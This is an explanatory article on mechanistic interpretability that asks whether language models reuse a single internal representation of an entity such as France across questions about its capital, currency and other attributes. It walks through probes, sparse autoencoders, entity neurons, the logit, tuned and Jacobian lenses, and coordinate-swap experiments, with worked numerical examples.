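# How language models reuse one internal representation of an entity across tasks

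## What it means for a language model to reuse a representation

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Given the words "The capital of France is", it scores every possible next piece of text, and a competent model gives "Paris" the highest score. The same model can usually complete sentences about France's currency (the euro), main language (French) and continent (Europe). Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the internal computations of neural networks. Researchers in this field ask what the computations behind these four abilities have in common.

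In the question "What is the capital of France?", France is the entity, the thing the question is about. "Capital of" is a relation, and Paris is an attribute, the value of that relation for France.

On the shared account, the model turns the wording of each question into an internal state that stands for France. Four later computations take this state as input, and each produces a different attribute. On the separate-routes account, each question has its own path from wording to answer. "France" and "capital" together lead to Paris, "France" and "currency" lead to the euro, and nothing inside the network stands for France in all four cases.

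Both accounts predict four correct answers, so telling them apart requires changing the model's internal state. If the representation is shared, one change to the state for France should alter all four answers, whereas separate routes would need four changes. A model might also combine the two, either by sharing a representation between capital and currency but using a separate route for continent, or by having both a shared representation and a shortcut.

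### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. At every token position the model keeps one running vector, the residual stream, which each layer reads from and adds to. ("Reading" means only that the layer's output depends on what the vector contains.)

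Each layer has two parts. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, write the work of a layer as two additions. Leaving out a rescaling step, and with h for the residual stream, they are:

h′ = h + Attn(h)

h_new = h′ + MLP(h′)

Attn stands for attention, which moves information between token positions. Each attention head, one of several that work in parallel, computes weights over positions and adds a weighted mix of the information it extracts from them to the current position. In a language model, a head can use only the current and earlier positions. MLP stands for multi-layer perceptron, a block that transforms the vector at one position without using the vectors at other positions. Barez and colleagues describe attention as mainly routing and combining information, and MLP blocks as often transforming features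 and retrieving facts.

Both parts add to the stream, so the vector at any layer equals the initial token vector plus everything the blocks have written so far. This lets an early block write a representation of France that any number of later blocks can read. It also means that information can stay in the stream long after the last block that uses it.

Position also matters. In "The capital of France is", the model predicts the next token from the vector at "is", one token after "France". Attention therefore has to move information from "France" to "is". Whether it moves a representation of the country or an attribute the model has already retrieved depends on how the model recalls facts.

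### Features and superposition

What could stand for France in such a vector? A single neuron would be the simplest candidate, but individual neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, a property that researchers call polysemanticity. They have therefore turned to directions in the space of all possible activation vectors. A feature, in the sense used here, is a direction that stands for one concept. If φ₁, φ₂ and so on are such directions, a model's activation is approximately a weighted sum of them:

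h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + …

The weight α₁ is the strength of the first concept in h, and the dot product of φ₁ with h approximates it. Adding more of φ₁ to h should push the model's behaviour towards the concept. Barez and colleagues include this influence in their definition of a feature, which must both predict a concept and affect how the model expresses it. They treat the linear picture as an approximation that holds in some settings, because researchers have also found information that lies along curved surfaces or spreads over several interacting subspaces.

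A space of d dimensions has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions, and a model plausibly needs to represent many more concepts than that. According to the superposition hypothesis, models fit in the extra concepts by using directions that are nearly perpendicular, which causes interference between them. If the directions for France and wine each have length 1 and their dot product is 0.1, adding 5 units of France also raises the reading for wine by 0.5. Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models. Polysemantic neurons fit it well, but Barez and colleagues cite work in which such neurons appear even when a network has no more features than neurons.

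Intervening along a model's France direction may disturb neighbouring concepts, so experimenters need controls. Even if the intervention works, the model might hold France in several forms, with some tasks using one and some another. Barez and colleagues similarly point out that researchers can use a single direction to steer a model towards or away from refusing requests, but that this does not show that the direction captures everything about how the model represents refusal. "Shared representation" here therefore means a single feature or activation pattern for an entity that several different tasks causally depend on.

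### What sharing can save

One reason to expect a language model to reuse representations is efficiency. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 paper from the AI company Anthropic, describes a common format that lets the model write an intermediate result once for many processes to read.

Suppose a model knows 200 countries, a text can indicate each country in 5 ways (its name, its name in another language, a landmark, its neighbours, a national dish), and questions cover 4 relations. If the model needs a separate link to an answer for each combination of country, way of indicating it and relation, it needs 5 × 4 × 200 = 4,000 links. If it uses one shared representation of each country, it needs 5 × 200 = 1,000 links from the wordings to the countries and 4 × 200 = 800 from the countries to their attributes, or 1,800 in total. These figures are illustrative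 and are not measurements of a real model.

The model has to store the 800 facts linking countries to attributes whether or not it shares a representation of each country, because no rule derives "Paris" or the euro from the idea of France. Sharing lets the model store each fact once, whereas separate routes store it five times, once for each way of indicating a country.

With N entities, w ways of indicating each and r relations, separate routes need w × r × N links and a shared representation needs (w + r) × N. Sharing therefore needs fewer links only when w × r exceeds w + r. For 200 countries and four relations, if texts indicated each country in just one way, separate routes would need 800 links and a shared representation 1,000. When there are several ways of indicating each country, the saving from sharing grows as relations are added. With five ways, a fifth relation adds 200 links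 with sharing and 1,000 without it. One might therefore expect models to share representations of entities that texts indicate in many ways and ask many kinds of question about, and to use direct routes for stock phrases.

This is only a reason to look for reuse. Training does not minimise the number of links, and a transformer has no separate units that correspond to them, since the same weights help store many facts.

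### Why decoding does not show use

The easiest way to look for a representation of France is to fit a probe. Researchers run the model on many prompts, record the activations at some layer, and train a small classifier to predict from them which country each prompt is about. If the classifier does well on prompts it has not seen, the activations contain information about the country.

A probe's success on the four France questions is almost no evidence that the model shares a representation across them. Every prompt contains the word "France", and the residual stream at that position starts out encoding the token's identity, so a probe would succeed whether the model used a shared representation or separate routes. A sufficiently powerful probe can also find patterns in noise. Researchers check for this by training the same kind of probe on random labels and comparing the two accuracies,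 but this doesn't show whether any later layer uses what the probe found.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a plain-language summary of the company's paper, compares information that is present in a model but unused to a scoreboard, which tracks a game without affecting it. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found such information in a 12-layer vision transformer, which handles patches of an image much as a language model handles tokens. The model had been fine-tuned to count black shapes on a grid. In the final layers, probes decoded the count with more than 90% accuracy from the vectors at patches that contained objects. But when Huang and Chang used activation patching, copying the vector at one of these positions from a run on one image into a run on another, the model's answer did not change.

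In the middle layers, by contrast, the probes recovered the count from object patches only weakly. But when Huang and Chang replaced an object's vector in a one-object image with the same object's vector from a two-object image, the answer changed from 1 to 2. A vector can therefore affect the answer even when a probe recovers little from it. The model and its task are far simpler than a language model answering questions about countries, so the result doesn't show at which layers of other models there would be a mismatch between what a probe recovers and what affects the answer.

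*Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) examined how a language model represents the expertise of its conversation partner. Probes recovered this information best at layer 8, but intervening there had no effect on the model's behaviour. Interventions began to affect behaviour only near layer 36. The experiment covers one model and 28 base conversations, which the same model generated, and the paper presents it as an initial demonstration.

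Experimenters can close the gap by deleting what the probe found and watching the output. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) credits this method, amnesic probing, which dates from 2021, with making the distinction explicit: the accuracy of a probe turned out to be no reliable guide to how much a task needed the information. In the simplest case the probe has a single direction w, and the experimenter subtracts the part of the activation that lies along it:

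h̃ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

If performance drops, the deleted part mattered, provided that the deletion did not damage anything else. If performance holds, the intact model may still have used the information, because, as Barez and colleagues point out, a redundant copy or an alternative pathway may have preserved the behaviour.

### Four claims about sharing

The statement that a model "reuses its representation of France" can mean at least four things, here in rising order of strength:

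1. Decoding: a probe can recover the entity from the model's activations in every task.
2. Control: changing one representation changes the answer in every task.
3. Necessity: the tasks fail when the representation is gone.
4. Common readers: the same attention heads and MLP blocks read the representation in every task.

A higher claim in this order does not always imply the ones below it. In the counting experiment, vectors that a linear probe could barely read still controlled the answer.

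A good test of decoding would fit a probe to identify the country in questions about capitals, then apply it unchanged to questions about currencies, preferably with prompts that describe the country without naming it. This is a stricter test than fitting a new probe for each relation, because separate probes might each pick up a different pattern. Repeated failure would be evidence against a shared representation, but only to the extent that the probes could have detected one. Even complete success would leave open the possibility that the model doesn't use the representation to produce its answers.

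To test whether a representation controls a model's answers, researchers replace the representation of France with that of China and leave the prompt unchanged. The answers should then change to Beijing for the capital and the yuan for the currency. If the model also answered "Beijing" to the currency question, the edit would have introduced a general association with China without making the model treat China as the country in question. Anthropic reports that a swap of this kind redirected four France questions correctly, though wider trials were less uniform. It argues that if the model kept a separate copy of the country for each kind of question, one edit would have reached at most one of them. This argument works for copies that lie along different directions. If several copies shared a direction, an edit at every token position could change them all, so the location of the edit matters.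 The claim that the model reuses one representation would fail if an edit that redirected the capital question did not affect the currency question, and each relation needed its own edit.

A changed answer also does not show how much of the receiving question's response the intervention has reproduced, as Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) note in *Cross-Prompt Reuse of Entity-Replacement Responses*. The intervention's effect should be compared with the effect of writing a different entity into that question. An internal edit might make the expected word the most probable answer and still produce only part of the shift in probabilities that the new name would have caused.

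Researchers can test whether a representation is necessary for a task by ablation, which removes a feature or component from the computation. Barez and colleagues define a necessity score as 1 minus the ratio of performance after ablation to performance before it. If a model answered 90 of 100 questions about capitals correctly, but only 30 after its representations of France and other countries were removed, the score would be 1 − 30/90, or about 0.67. The score has to be compared with the effect of removing random components of the same size, and the ablation should leave performance on unrelated tasks intact. If performance on a task doesn't change, that is evidence that the representation isn't necessary for that task, even if the model normally uses it and has a backup. A representation may well be necessary for some tasks and not others. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace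 in Language Models* reports that suppressing a broad class of word-linked representations barely affected many simple tasks but made the model fail questions that required several steps of inference.

The claim of common readers is that the same downstream components read the representation in different tasks. Experimenters would have evidence for it if they found a set of heads and MLP blocks that respond to the France vector in both capital and currency prompts, and if the model lost both answers when they blocked that set from reading the vector. If blocking one set stopped the capital answers but left the currency answers intact, the two tasks would have different readers. That result would not support the separate-routes account, because the shared account describes four different computations reading one state.

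Measurements of a model's weights provide only indirect evidence about this claim. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* found that MLP blocks in the middle layers amplify certain word-linked directions roughly ten times as strongly as random ones. Many blocks could use these directions, but an average over weights does not show which blocks use the representation of France when the question is about its currency. Identifying them requires comparing prompts about different relations and intervening on the components between the country and the answer.

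## Finding a candidate representation of an entity

To test whether a model reuses a representation of France, researchers first need a vector, a neuron or a group of features that might be that representation. The methods for finding one differ in the data and compute they need and in how they fail.

### Differences between averages

The simplest method needs no training. The experimenter runs the model on prompts about France, records the residual stream at one layer and one token position, and averages the vectors. This average contains much that has nothing to do with France, such as the format of the prompts, so the experimenter subtracts the average for other entities:

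d_France = (mean of h over prompts about France) − (mean of h over prompts about other entities)

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes two ways to build a vector that represents an entity or concept. In the first, Anthropic's researchers asked their model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to talk about a concept, recorded the vector just before its reply, and subtracted the average over 100 other concepts. In the second, they used prompts that implied the same entity through different clues and asked different questions about it. The second method is better for studying reuse, because averaging over the prompts tends to cancel anything specific to one wording or question.

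The method needs only a modest number of model runs. Its usual failure is contamination. *J-Space* (2026), a community article on the AI platform Hugging Face, points out that the vector may mix the target concept with anything else that differs between the two sets of examples. If the prompts about France mention wine more often than the others do, d_France will also partly represent wine, and an intervention along d_France may work because of the France component, the wine component or both.

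Much of such a vector may also have little influence on the answer. Anthropic's researchers split their vectors for unstated entities into a part they could build from a few directions linked to single words, and a remainder. The word-linked part typically explained only 10–15% of the vector's variance. Yet swapping only this part for another entity's changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials over 90 questions, compared with 28% for swapping only the remainder. When the researchers held the entity's word-linked coordinates at their original values, the remainder's success rate fell to 6%. The remainder, which held most of what distinguished one entity's average from the others, therefore affected the answer mainly through the word-linked part, if at all.

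### Trained probes

A linear probe, the classifier used to test decoding, also gives a direction that can serve as the candidate representation. The probe scores an activation h by w·h + b, where w and b are trained to separate examples about France from the rest, and the direction is w. Probes are easy to train once a researcher has labelled examples, but each one covers a single concept that the researcher chose in advance.

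The direction that best separates France from other countries can differ greatly from the direction in which France moves the activation. Linear discriminant analysis, a standard way of fitting a linear classifier, makes the difference explicit. It computes

w = Σ⁻¹ d

where d is the difference between averages and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much the numbers in the activation vary and how far they vary together. Suppose an activation has two numbers that vary independently. France raises the first by 2 and the second by 1, so d = (2, 1). If the first has a variance of 4 and the second a variance of 0.25, then w = (2/4, 1/0.25) = (0.5, 4). The probe relies almost entirely on the second number, because it varies less for other reasons, even though France has a larger effect on the first.

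That makes w good for detection but doubtful for intervention, because adding it to an activation would push the second number far outside its usual range and barely change the first. A failed intervention along a probe direction is therefore weak evidence that the model does not use the information.

### Sparse autoencoders

With a probe or a difference between averages, the researcher has to decide beforehand to look for France. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a large dictionary of features without being given any labels. It is a small network that takes in an activation h, turns it into a long list of feature strengths f, and rebuilds the activation from them. In a common version:

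f = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec

ReLU sets negative values to zero. Training adjusts the weights to minimise ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖f‖₁. The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activation, while the second penalises the total strength of the features, so that most of them are zero for any given input. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, so the model learns a weighted sum of directions like the one the superposition hypothesis describes. One dictionary in Anthropic's paper has about a million features for a single layer.

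To find a candidate representation of France, researchers look for features that are active in texts about France and inactive elsewhere. They then read the passages that activate each feature most strongly, or have a language model describe them. *J-Space* lists the steps required, which are collecting activations, training a dictionary for a particular place in the model and degree of sparsity, evaluating it, and working out what the features mean. Many features track small details of a text. In Anthropic's dictionary, one responded to the loop variable in computer code that counts down, and another to the first digit of a page range in a citation.

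The SAE's training objective does not require one feature for each entity. The SAE might learn separate features for France as a place, its politics and its football, or combine France with something often mentioned alongside it in a single feature. So if questions about France's capital activated one feature and questions about its currency another, the model might have two representations of France, or the SAE might have split one representation into two features. Some researchers therefore work with groups of features that are active together.

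### Single neurons

Many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, but some may be specific to one entity. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) searched for such neurons in MLP blocks and called them entity cells. The name comes from the "grandmother cell" of neuroscience, a hypothetical brain cell that responds to one familiar person. An MLP neuron responds to a pattern in the residual stream and adds a fixed vector to the stream, scaled by the strength of its response. An entity cell would respond to mentions of one entity and add a vector that later layers could use to recall facts about that entity.

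The search covered 200 popular entities from PopQA, a set of questions about people, places, films and other subjects. For each entity, Yona and colleagues filled in templates such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and recorded the activation of every MLP neuron at the last token of the name. They converted each activation into a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which it differed from that neuron's average over 399 generic prompts. They then ranked the neurons by a stability score:

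S = (mean of z)² / (standard deviation of z + ε)

The mean and standard deviation are calculated across the prompts about the entity, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A neuron with a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 1 scores 36, while one with a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 4 scores 16. The neuron with the highest score becomes the candidate.

The procedure takes little compute, but the paper uses two prompts per entity and acknowledges that this can make the result for an individual entity unstable. A neuron with z-scores of 2.00 and 2.02 would score about five times as high as one with z-scores of 8 and 10, so a neuron whose responses agree by chance can outrank one that responds much more strongly.

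In Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 28 layers, the top neuron was in the first six layers for 198 of the 200 entities. To test each neuron's causal role, Yona and colleagues ran an ablation test in which they multiplied its activation by factors down to −3. Negative factors reverse the neuron's output. Ablating the Obama neuron reduced a measure of the model's recall of facts about Obama from 1.0 to 0.123, while the same measure for Trump stayed at 0.996. For 131 of the 200 neurons, ablation substantially reduced recall of the matching entity without destabilising the model.

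In the injection test, Yona and colleagues checked whether a cell can supply a missing entity. They replaced the name in a question with "X", set the vector at that position to an average over entities, and then set the cell to a value based on its activation when the name was present. They counted an answer as correct if its first token was among the model's five most probable next tokens. On the 109 questions the model had answered correctly with the name present, injecting the right cell gave a correct answer 63.3% of the time, compared with 1.8% for another entity's cell or the average alone.

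To pass at the entity level, an injection had to restore at least 30% of the probability that the right answer had when the name was present, and beat both controls by a margin. Of the 131 cells that had passed ablation, 75 passed this test (37.5% of the original 200), and 74 of those needed no additional neurons. This is probably an overestimate, because Yona and colleagues chose the best of nine injection strengths for each entity, and the largest strength moved the neuron 200 times as far from its average as the real name did.

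Results were weaker in other model families:

| Model | Cells that passed ablation, of 200 | Of these, cells that passed injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |

Yona and colleagues found that the top-ranked neuron for Obama in Qwen2.5-7B usually stayed the same when they misspelled his name, as did the one for Paris when they wrote the name in other scripts. They take this as evidence that the neurons encode identity rather than a particular string of characters. Their table complicates that interpretation. It lists the same neuron for Japan and the Empire of Japan, which passed the ablation test under both names, one neuron for Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid, and another for Troy and Helen of Troy. In each pair the two names end in the same word, and the search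 uses activations at the end of the name, so a neuron that responds to that word could rank first for both. The last word does not always determine the neuron, though, since Mexico and New Mexico have different ones. But a neuron shared by a city and its football club cannot by itself distinguish questions about the two, so other parts of the model must do so.

Coverage is also uneven. France is not among the 200 entities, and China's cell failed the ablation test. The search requires a position where the text names the entity, so it finds no candidate when a prompt only implies a country.

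### Reading an activation through the vocabulary

The last family of methods uses the model's own vocabulary to label directions. At the end of a transformer, an unembedding matrix W_U converts the residual stream into a score for each token, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. The row of W_U for "France", written w_France here, is the direction that raises the score of "France".

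The logit lens applies this final step to an activation from an earlier layer ℓ:

logit lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(h_ℓ))

Here norm is the model's usual rescaling step. The method needs no fitting, but it assumes that layer ℓ represents concepts in the same coordinates as the output. This is roughly true in late layers and increasingly false in earlier ones. The tuned lens is meant to correct this mismatch. It uses a separate learned matrix and constant vector for each layer, trained to make the readout match the model's final prediction.

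The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Anthropic's researchers introduced in July 2026, replaces the learned map with a measured one. A Jacobian is a table of rates of change. Its entry in row i and column j gives the change in the i-th number of the final residual stream for a small change in the j-th number of the stream at layer ℓ. Anthropic's researchers averaged this table over many cases:

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

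E is the average over starting positions t, all positions t′ from t onwards, and 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens drawn from text like the model's training data. It includes later positions because a representation may affect what the model writes several words further on. In practice, the researchers measured changes at the second-to-last layer because including the final block sometimes added noise.

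The readout passes the activation through this average map before the unembedding:

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

Sorting the scores gives a list of words that the activation tends, on average, to make the model produce now or later. Each token also has its own vector at layer ℓ, which is a row of the matrix W_U J_ℓ. For France:

v_France = J_ℓᵀ w_France

Apart from the rescaling, the J-lens score for "France" is the dot product of v_France with the activation. To compare this with the logit lens, suppose that w_France = (1, 0) and that the later layers turn an activation of (0, 1) into (2, 1) on average. The logit lens gives "France" a score of 0, because (0, 1) has no component along w_France, while the J-lens gives it a score of 2.

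A Jacobian from a single prompt would mix the model's general disposition to mention France with the particular use of France in that prompt. Averaging across prompts is meant to keep only the general disposition. Computing the average takes one backward pass per residual-stream dimension for each prompt. A readout then needs only one matrix multiplication per layer and the unembedding. The lens doesn't require labels or a trained dictionary.

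### The J-space

A vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions. The lens vectors can therefore combine to produce essentially any activation, usually in many different ways, and an unrestricted combination would reveal little. Anthropic's researchers allow only a few vectors, with no negative weights:

h ≈ c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … + c_k v_k, with every c ≥ 0

The J-space is the set of activations that can be written exactly as a sum of a limited number of lens vectors, usually at most 25. The J-space component of any other activation is the nearest point in that set, which the researchers approximate with a search algorithm called gradient pursuit. The J-space is not a vector space, because the sum of two activations that each need 25 lens vectors may need 50 and so fall outside the set.

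The decomposition can differ from the ranked list. An activation about France might have high scores for "France", "French" and "Paris" simply because their vectors overlap. The decomposition is a search for the few vectors that together best rebuild the activation, so it might include only one of the three.

To find the limit of 25, the researchers added lens vectors until the next one improved the fit less than a random control vector did. In the middle layers, this happened at a median of about 25 vectors. These vectors explained at most 10% more of the variance in activations than the random controls. Most of what the residual stream contains therefore lies outside the J-space, and a researcher who searches only the J-space may miss representations in another format.

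### Recovering an entity that the text never names

Prompts that imply an entity without naming it are a demanding test of a lens. Anthropic's researchers assembled six sets of prompts in which the model had to compute a concept that neither appeared in the text nor was the next word, and checked how high each lens ranked that concept. The sets included two-hop questions, word associations, arithmetic, rhymes and misspelled words. The J-lens did best on all six. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on two-hop questions and word associations, and substantial on the other four. The tuned lens came last, and it recovered almost nothing on the rhymes and word associations.

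One two-hop question had Mars as its unstated step and red as its answer. The J-lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red" as its top readings. The logit lens also gave "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but produced meaningless fragments below layer 58 (layers are numbered from 0 to 100 regardless of how many the model has). The tuned lens gave "red" from layer 38 onwards, with "Mars" only at lower ranks.

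The tuned lens behaves this way because it is trained to predict the final output, and this training rewards it for predicting the answer as early as possible, even from indirect signs. The ranking of the three lenses is almost reversed on how well they match the model's next-token predictions. The tuned lens is best at every depth, and the J-lens is worst through most of the network.

Removing the J-lens direction for the unstated concept in two-hop questions changed the model's output distribution about twice as much as removing the logit-lens or tuned-lens direction. The team that designed the J-lens made these comparisons on Anthropic's own models. *J-Space* gives a small outside example from Gemma 3 4B, an open Google model with 34 layers. On a prompt about the animal that spins webs, "spiders" was the top J-lens reading at layers 22 to 24, whereas "spider" appeared in the logit-lens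 readings only after layer 26.

For two-hop questions about countries, the logit lens may work nearly as well as the J-lens in later layers, and the J-lens is most useful somewhat earlier. Neither gives clear readings in roughly the first third of the network. The entity cells in Qwen2.5-7B also lie in roughly the first third of that model, so a lens reading there would be a poor check on them.

### Names longer than one token

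The J-lens has one vector for each token in the vocabulary, so it has none for a name that the model splits into several tokens. When the unstated step in a question was photosynthesis, the closest Anthropic's researchers could get with the J-lens was the fragment "phot". Country names such as "Burkina Faso" probably raise the same problem. One token can also stand for several things. "Georgia" is both a country and an American state, and a single vector has to cover both.

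If a country is missing from the readout, the model may still represent it in a form that does not correspond to any single token. Averaging the J-lens scores of a name's separate tokens did not help.

Anthropic's researchers also tried a method they call a template lens, which covers about 12,700 common words of any length. For each word, they had Claude write passages that stop just before the word would appear, averaged the model's activations at that point, and subtracted the average for all other words. They then multiplied this difference, d, by the inverse of the covariance matrix, Σ. Apart from a small stabilising term, the result is the linear discriminant w = Σ⁻¹d. On 126 two-hop questions whose unstated step was one to four tokens long, the template lens recovered long and short names about equally well, whereas the J-lens became much worse as names grew longer. But each new word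 requires a few hundred runs of the model, and the template lens sometimes shows the answer too early, as the tuned lens does. Like a probe, it finds what predicts a word without measuring what causes the model to produce it.

### What averaging selects

The J-lens does measure effects, but only their average, and an average favours some directions over others. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, worked out which ones. Their version of the lens averages over later positions only, leaving out the current one. For a direction v of length 1, they show that

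‖J v‖ = a(v) × ρ_τ(v) × ρ_c(v)

The left side is the size of v's average effect on the final residual stream, and so the weight the lens gives to v. On the right, a(v) is the average size of the separate effects, regardless of their direction. The other two factors lie between 0 and 1. Lag coherence, ρ_τ, is high when v has the same effect at every later position, and context coherence, ρ_c, is high when v has the same effect in every context.

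The proof is short. Let K be the Jacobian for one context and one distance between positions, and let G be the average of K over distances within that context. Then

a = mean ‖Kv‖

ρ_τ = mean ‖Gv‖ / mean ‖Kv‖

ρ_c = ‖mean Gv‖ / mean ‖Gv‖

When the three are multiplied, everything cancels except ‖mean Gv‖, which is ‖Jv‖.

Two possible directions for France illustrate this. The model uses the first to answer four kinds of question. It moves the output by 3 units towards "Paris" in questions about the capital, by 3 units towards "euro" in questions about the currency, and by 3 units towards the corresponding answers in questions about the language and the continent. If these four movements are perpendicular and equally common, their average has a length of only 1.5, and the context coherence is 0.5. The second direction moves the output by 2 units towards "France" in every context, so its average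 effect is 2. The lens therefore gives the second direction more weight, even though the first has a larger effect in each question.

The first direction is the one that the shared account of the France questions describes, but the lens would give it less weight. In a real model one direction may do both jobs, which would explain why lens vectors can influence answers as well as name entities, but the lens does not guarantee this. The selection is also biased against the separate-routes account. If the model had a separate representation of France for currency questions, with little effect elsewhere, averaging over general text would shrink it. The method would therefore tend to find a general France vector and no specialised ones under either account.

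Ostrow and colleagues tested the theory on small two-layer transformers. They generated sequences of tokens from three hidden variables, which the model had to track to predict the next token. In one experiment, a key in the preceding token determined whether a variable's value appeared unchanged or flipped, so the same token could imply opposite values in different contexts. One variable's value was flipped half the time, another's less often, and the third's never. The lens ranked the three variables in the predicted order, with the never-flipped variable first. The ranking also largely matched the prediction when they varied how long each variable's value persisted or how fast it changed from one token to the next.

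The sizes matched less well than the order. The context coherence of the variable that flipped half the time was much higher in the transformers than in the theoretically optimal predictor. The identity is exact and applies to a model of any size, but how strongly these preferences shape the vectors for countries in a large language model has not been tested.

Ostrow and colleagues also prove that a direction the lens selects may explain arbitrarily little or arbitrarily much of the variance, so a direction's share of the variance provides no independent check. The small share that lies in the J-space therefore doesn't indicate that its vectors are either unimportant or special.

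Other searches also favour candidates that are consistent across questions. The entity-cell score divides by a neuron's variation across prompts about different attributes, and averaging over varied questions about France cancels much of what is specific to any one of them. If such a candidate then appears in questions about both capitals and currencies, that is partly a result of how it was selected. Researchers therefore have to test reuse on outcomes that played no part in the search. For example, the J-lens vector for France is calculated from the average effect of activations on the word "France" in general text, which doesn't determine whether swapping it for China's vector will change the answers about both capitals and currencies to China's.

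## Swapping one country for another across many questions

If many computations use the same vector to identify France, replacing it with China's should redirect all of them. An earlier experiment tried a similar swap on a single question. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic had Claude 3.5 Haiku complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the model answered "Austin". They identified a group of active features for Texas, similar to the features of a sparse autoencoder. When they suppressed this group and activated one for California instead, the model answered "Sacramento". They also found a more direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model seemed to use both this path and a representation of the unstated state.

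A model that kept one representation of Texas for questions about capitals and another for questions about governors could give the same result. To test for reuse, researchers have to apply the same edit to questions about different attributes.

### The coordinate swap

The edit in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* exchanges the amounts of two concepts in an activation. Call the concept that the researchers take out the source, s, and the one they put in the target, t. The swap has three steps:

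1. Write the J-lens vectors of the two concepts side by side as the columns of a matrix: V = [v_s v_t].
2. Find the coordinates of the activation h: c = V⁺h.
3. Exchange the coordinates and add the resulting change to the activation: h_new = h + V(σ(c) − c).

V⁺, the pseudoinverse of V, gives the two numbers c_s and c_t that bring c_s v_s + c_t v_t as close as possible to h, and σ swaps them. Two separate dot products would not give these numbers, because v_France and v_China may overlap and the dot products would count the overlap twice.

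Take an activation of only three numbers, h = (2, 0.5, 3), with v_France = (1, 0, 0) and v_China = (0.6, 0.8, 0). The second number of h can come only from China, so China's coordinate is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. China then accounts for 0.6 × 0.625 = 0.375 of the first number, which leaves 1.625 for France. After the exchange, France has 0.625 and China 1.625, and the new activation is

0.625 × (1, 0, 0) + 1.625 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + (0, 0, 3) = (1.6, 1.3, 3)

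The third number stays at 3 because neither vector has a component there. In a real model, the swap leaves most of the activation unchanged in the same way. The prompt still contains the word "France", and any information about France outside the plane of the two vectors remains after the swap.

Multiplying out the formula gives a simpler version of the same edit:

h_new = h + (c_s − c_t)(v_t − v_s)

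The swap therefore moves the activation along the line from France towards China, by a distance that depends on how much larger the France coordinate is than the China coordinate. Here the difference is 1.625 − 0.625 = 1, so the edit adds (−0.4, 0.8, 0). If the two coordinates were equal, the swap would leave the activation unchanged.

Multiplying the change by a factor α greater than 1 makes the edit stronger. With α = 2, the new activation is (1.2, 2.1, 3), and its coordinates are −0.375 for France and 2.625 for China. A double-strength swap can thus make the France coordinate negative and the China coordinate larger than the original France coordinate.

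Anthropic's researchers apply the swap at every token position and across a band of middle layers. Exchanging two coordinates twice restores their original values, so repeating the exchange at each layer could undo it. The researchers call their swaps "clamped", which presumably means they hold the coordinates at the exchanged values throughout the band.

### Countries, months, animals and number words

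The main experiment used four categories of entity: countries, months, animals and number words. For each category, the researchers wrote four prompts, each applying a different function to an entity. The functions for countries include the capital, the main language and the continent. Each category has four entities, so there are 12 ways to choose one for the prompt and another to swap in. Across four categories and four functions, that makes 192 trials. A trial succeeds if the right answer for the swapped-in entity becomes the model's most probable output.

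The edit depends on the pair of entities, not on the question. For France and China, the formula uses the same v_France and v_China whether the prompt asks about the capital or the continent, so success on one question can't come from tuning the vectors to that question.

Of the 192 trials, 76 succeeded, or 40%. The categories differed greatly:

| Category | Successful trials at normal strength |
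|---|---|
| Countries | 42 of 48 |
| Months and animals together | 34 of 96 |
| Number words | 0 of 48 |

In the middle row, swaps worked on some months but rarely on animals. For countries, one pair of vectors usually redirects all the questions, as the shared account predicts, but this result doesn't extend to entities in general. The 192 trials involve only 16 entities, so they provide far fewer than 192 independent pieces of evidence.

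When a swap failed, the model usually kept its original answer, and the answer for the swapped-in entity often appeared lower in the model's ranked list of answers. Doubling the strength of the edit raised successes from 76 to 101. Many failures therefore look like edits in the right direction that were too small to change the top answer. However, some of the successes at double strength may depend on activations that the model would never produce on its own.

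Another experiment in the paper suggests that small differences in an edit could have large effects. The researchers mixed the input vectors of two country names in varying proportions and inserted the mixture into ordinary sentences, using 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences. In early layers, the activation moved smoothly from one country to the other as the proportion changed. From around layer 38 of 100, it stayed close to one country or the other and jumped between them at a threshold. If later layers respond to a swap in a similar way, an edit just short of a threshold might not change the answer, while a slightly larger one would. They may not respond that way, because the experiment mixed the countries at the input, while swaps act in the middle layers, where the activation is normally already close to one country.

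### Workspace loading

The researchers looked for a property of the unedited activations that would predict which swaps succeed. They call it workspace loading, and define it as the cosine similarity between the residual stream and the entity's J-lens vector:

loading = (h · v) / (‖h‖ ‖v‖)

The researchers average the loading over the entity's position and the position where they read the answer. In the three-number example, h · v_France is 2 and the length of h is about 3.64, so France's loading is 2 / 3.64, or about 0.55. In the experiment, countries had the highest loadings and number words the lowest, and the source entity's loading predicted swap success well.

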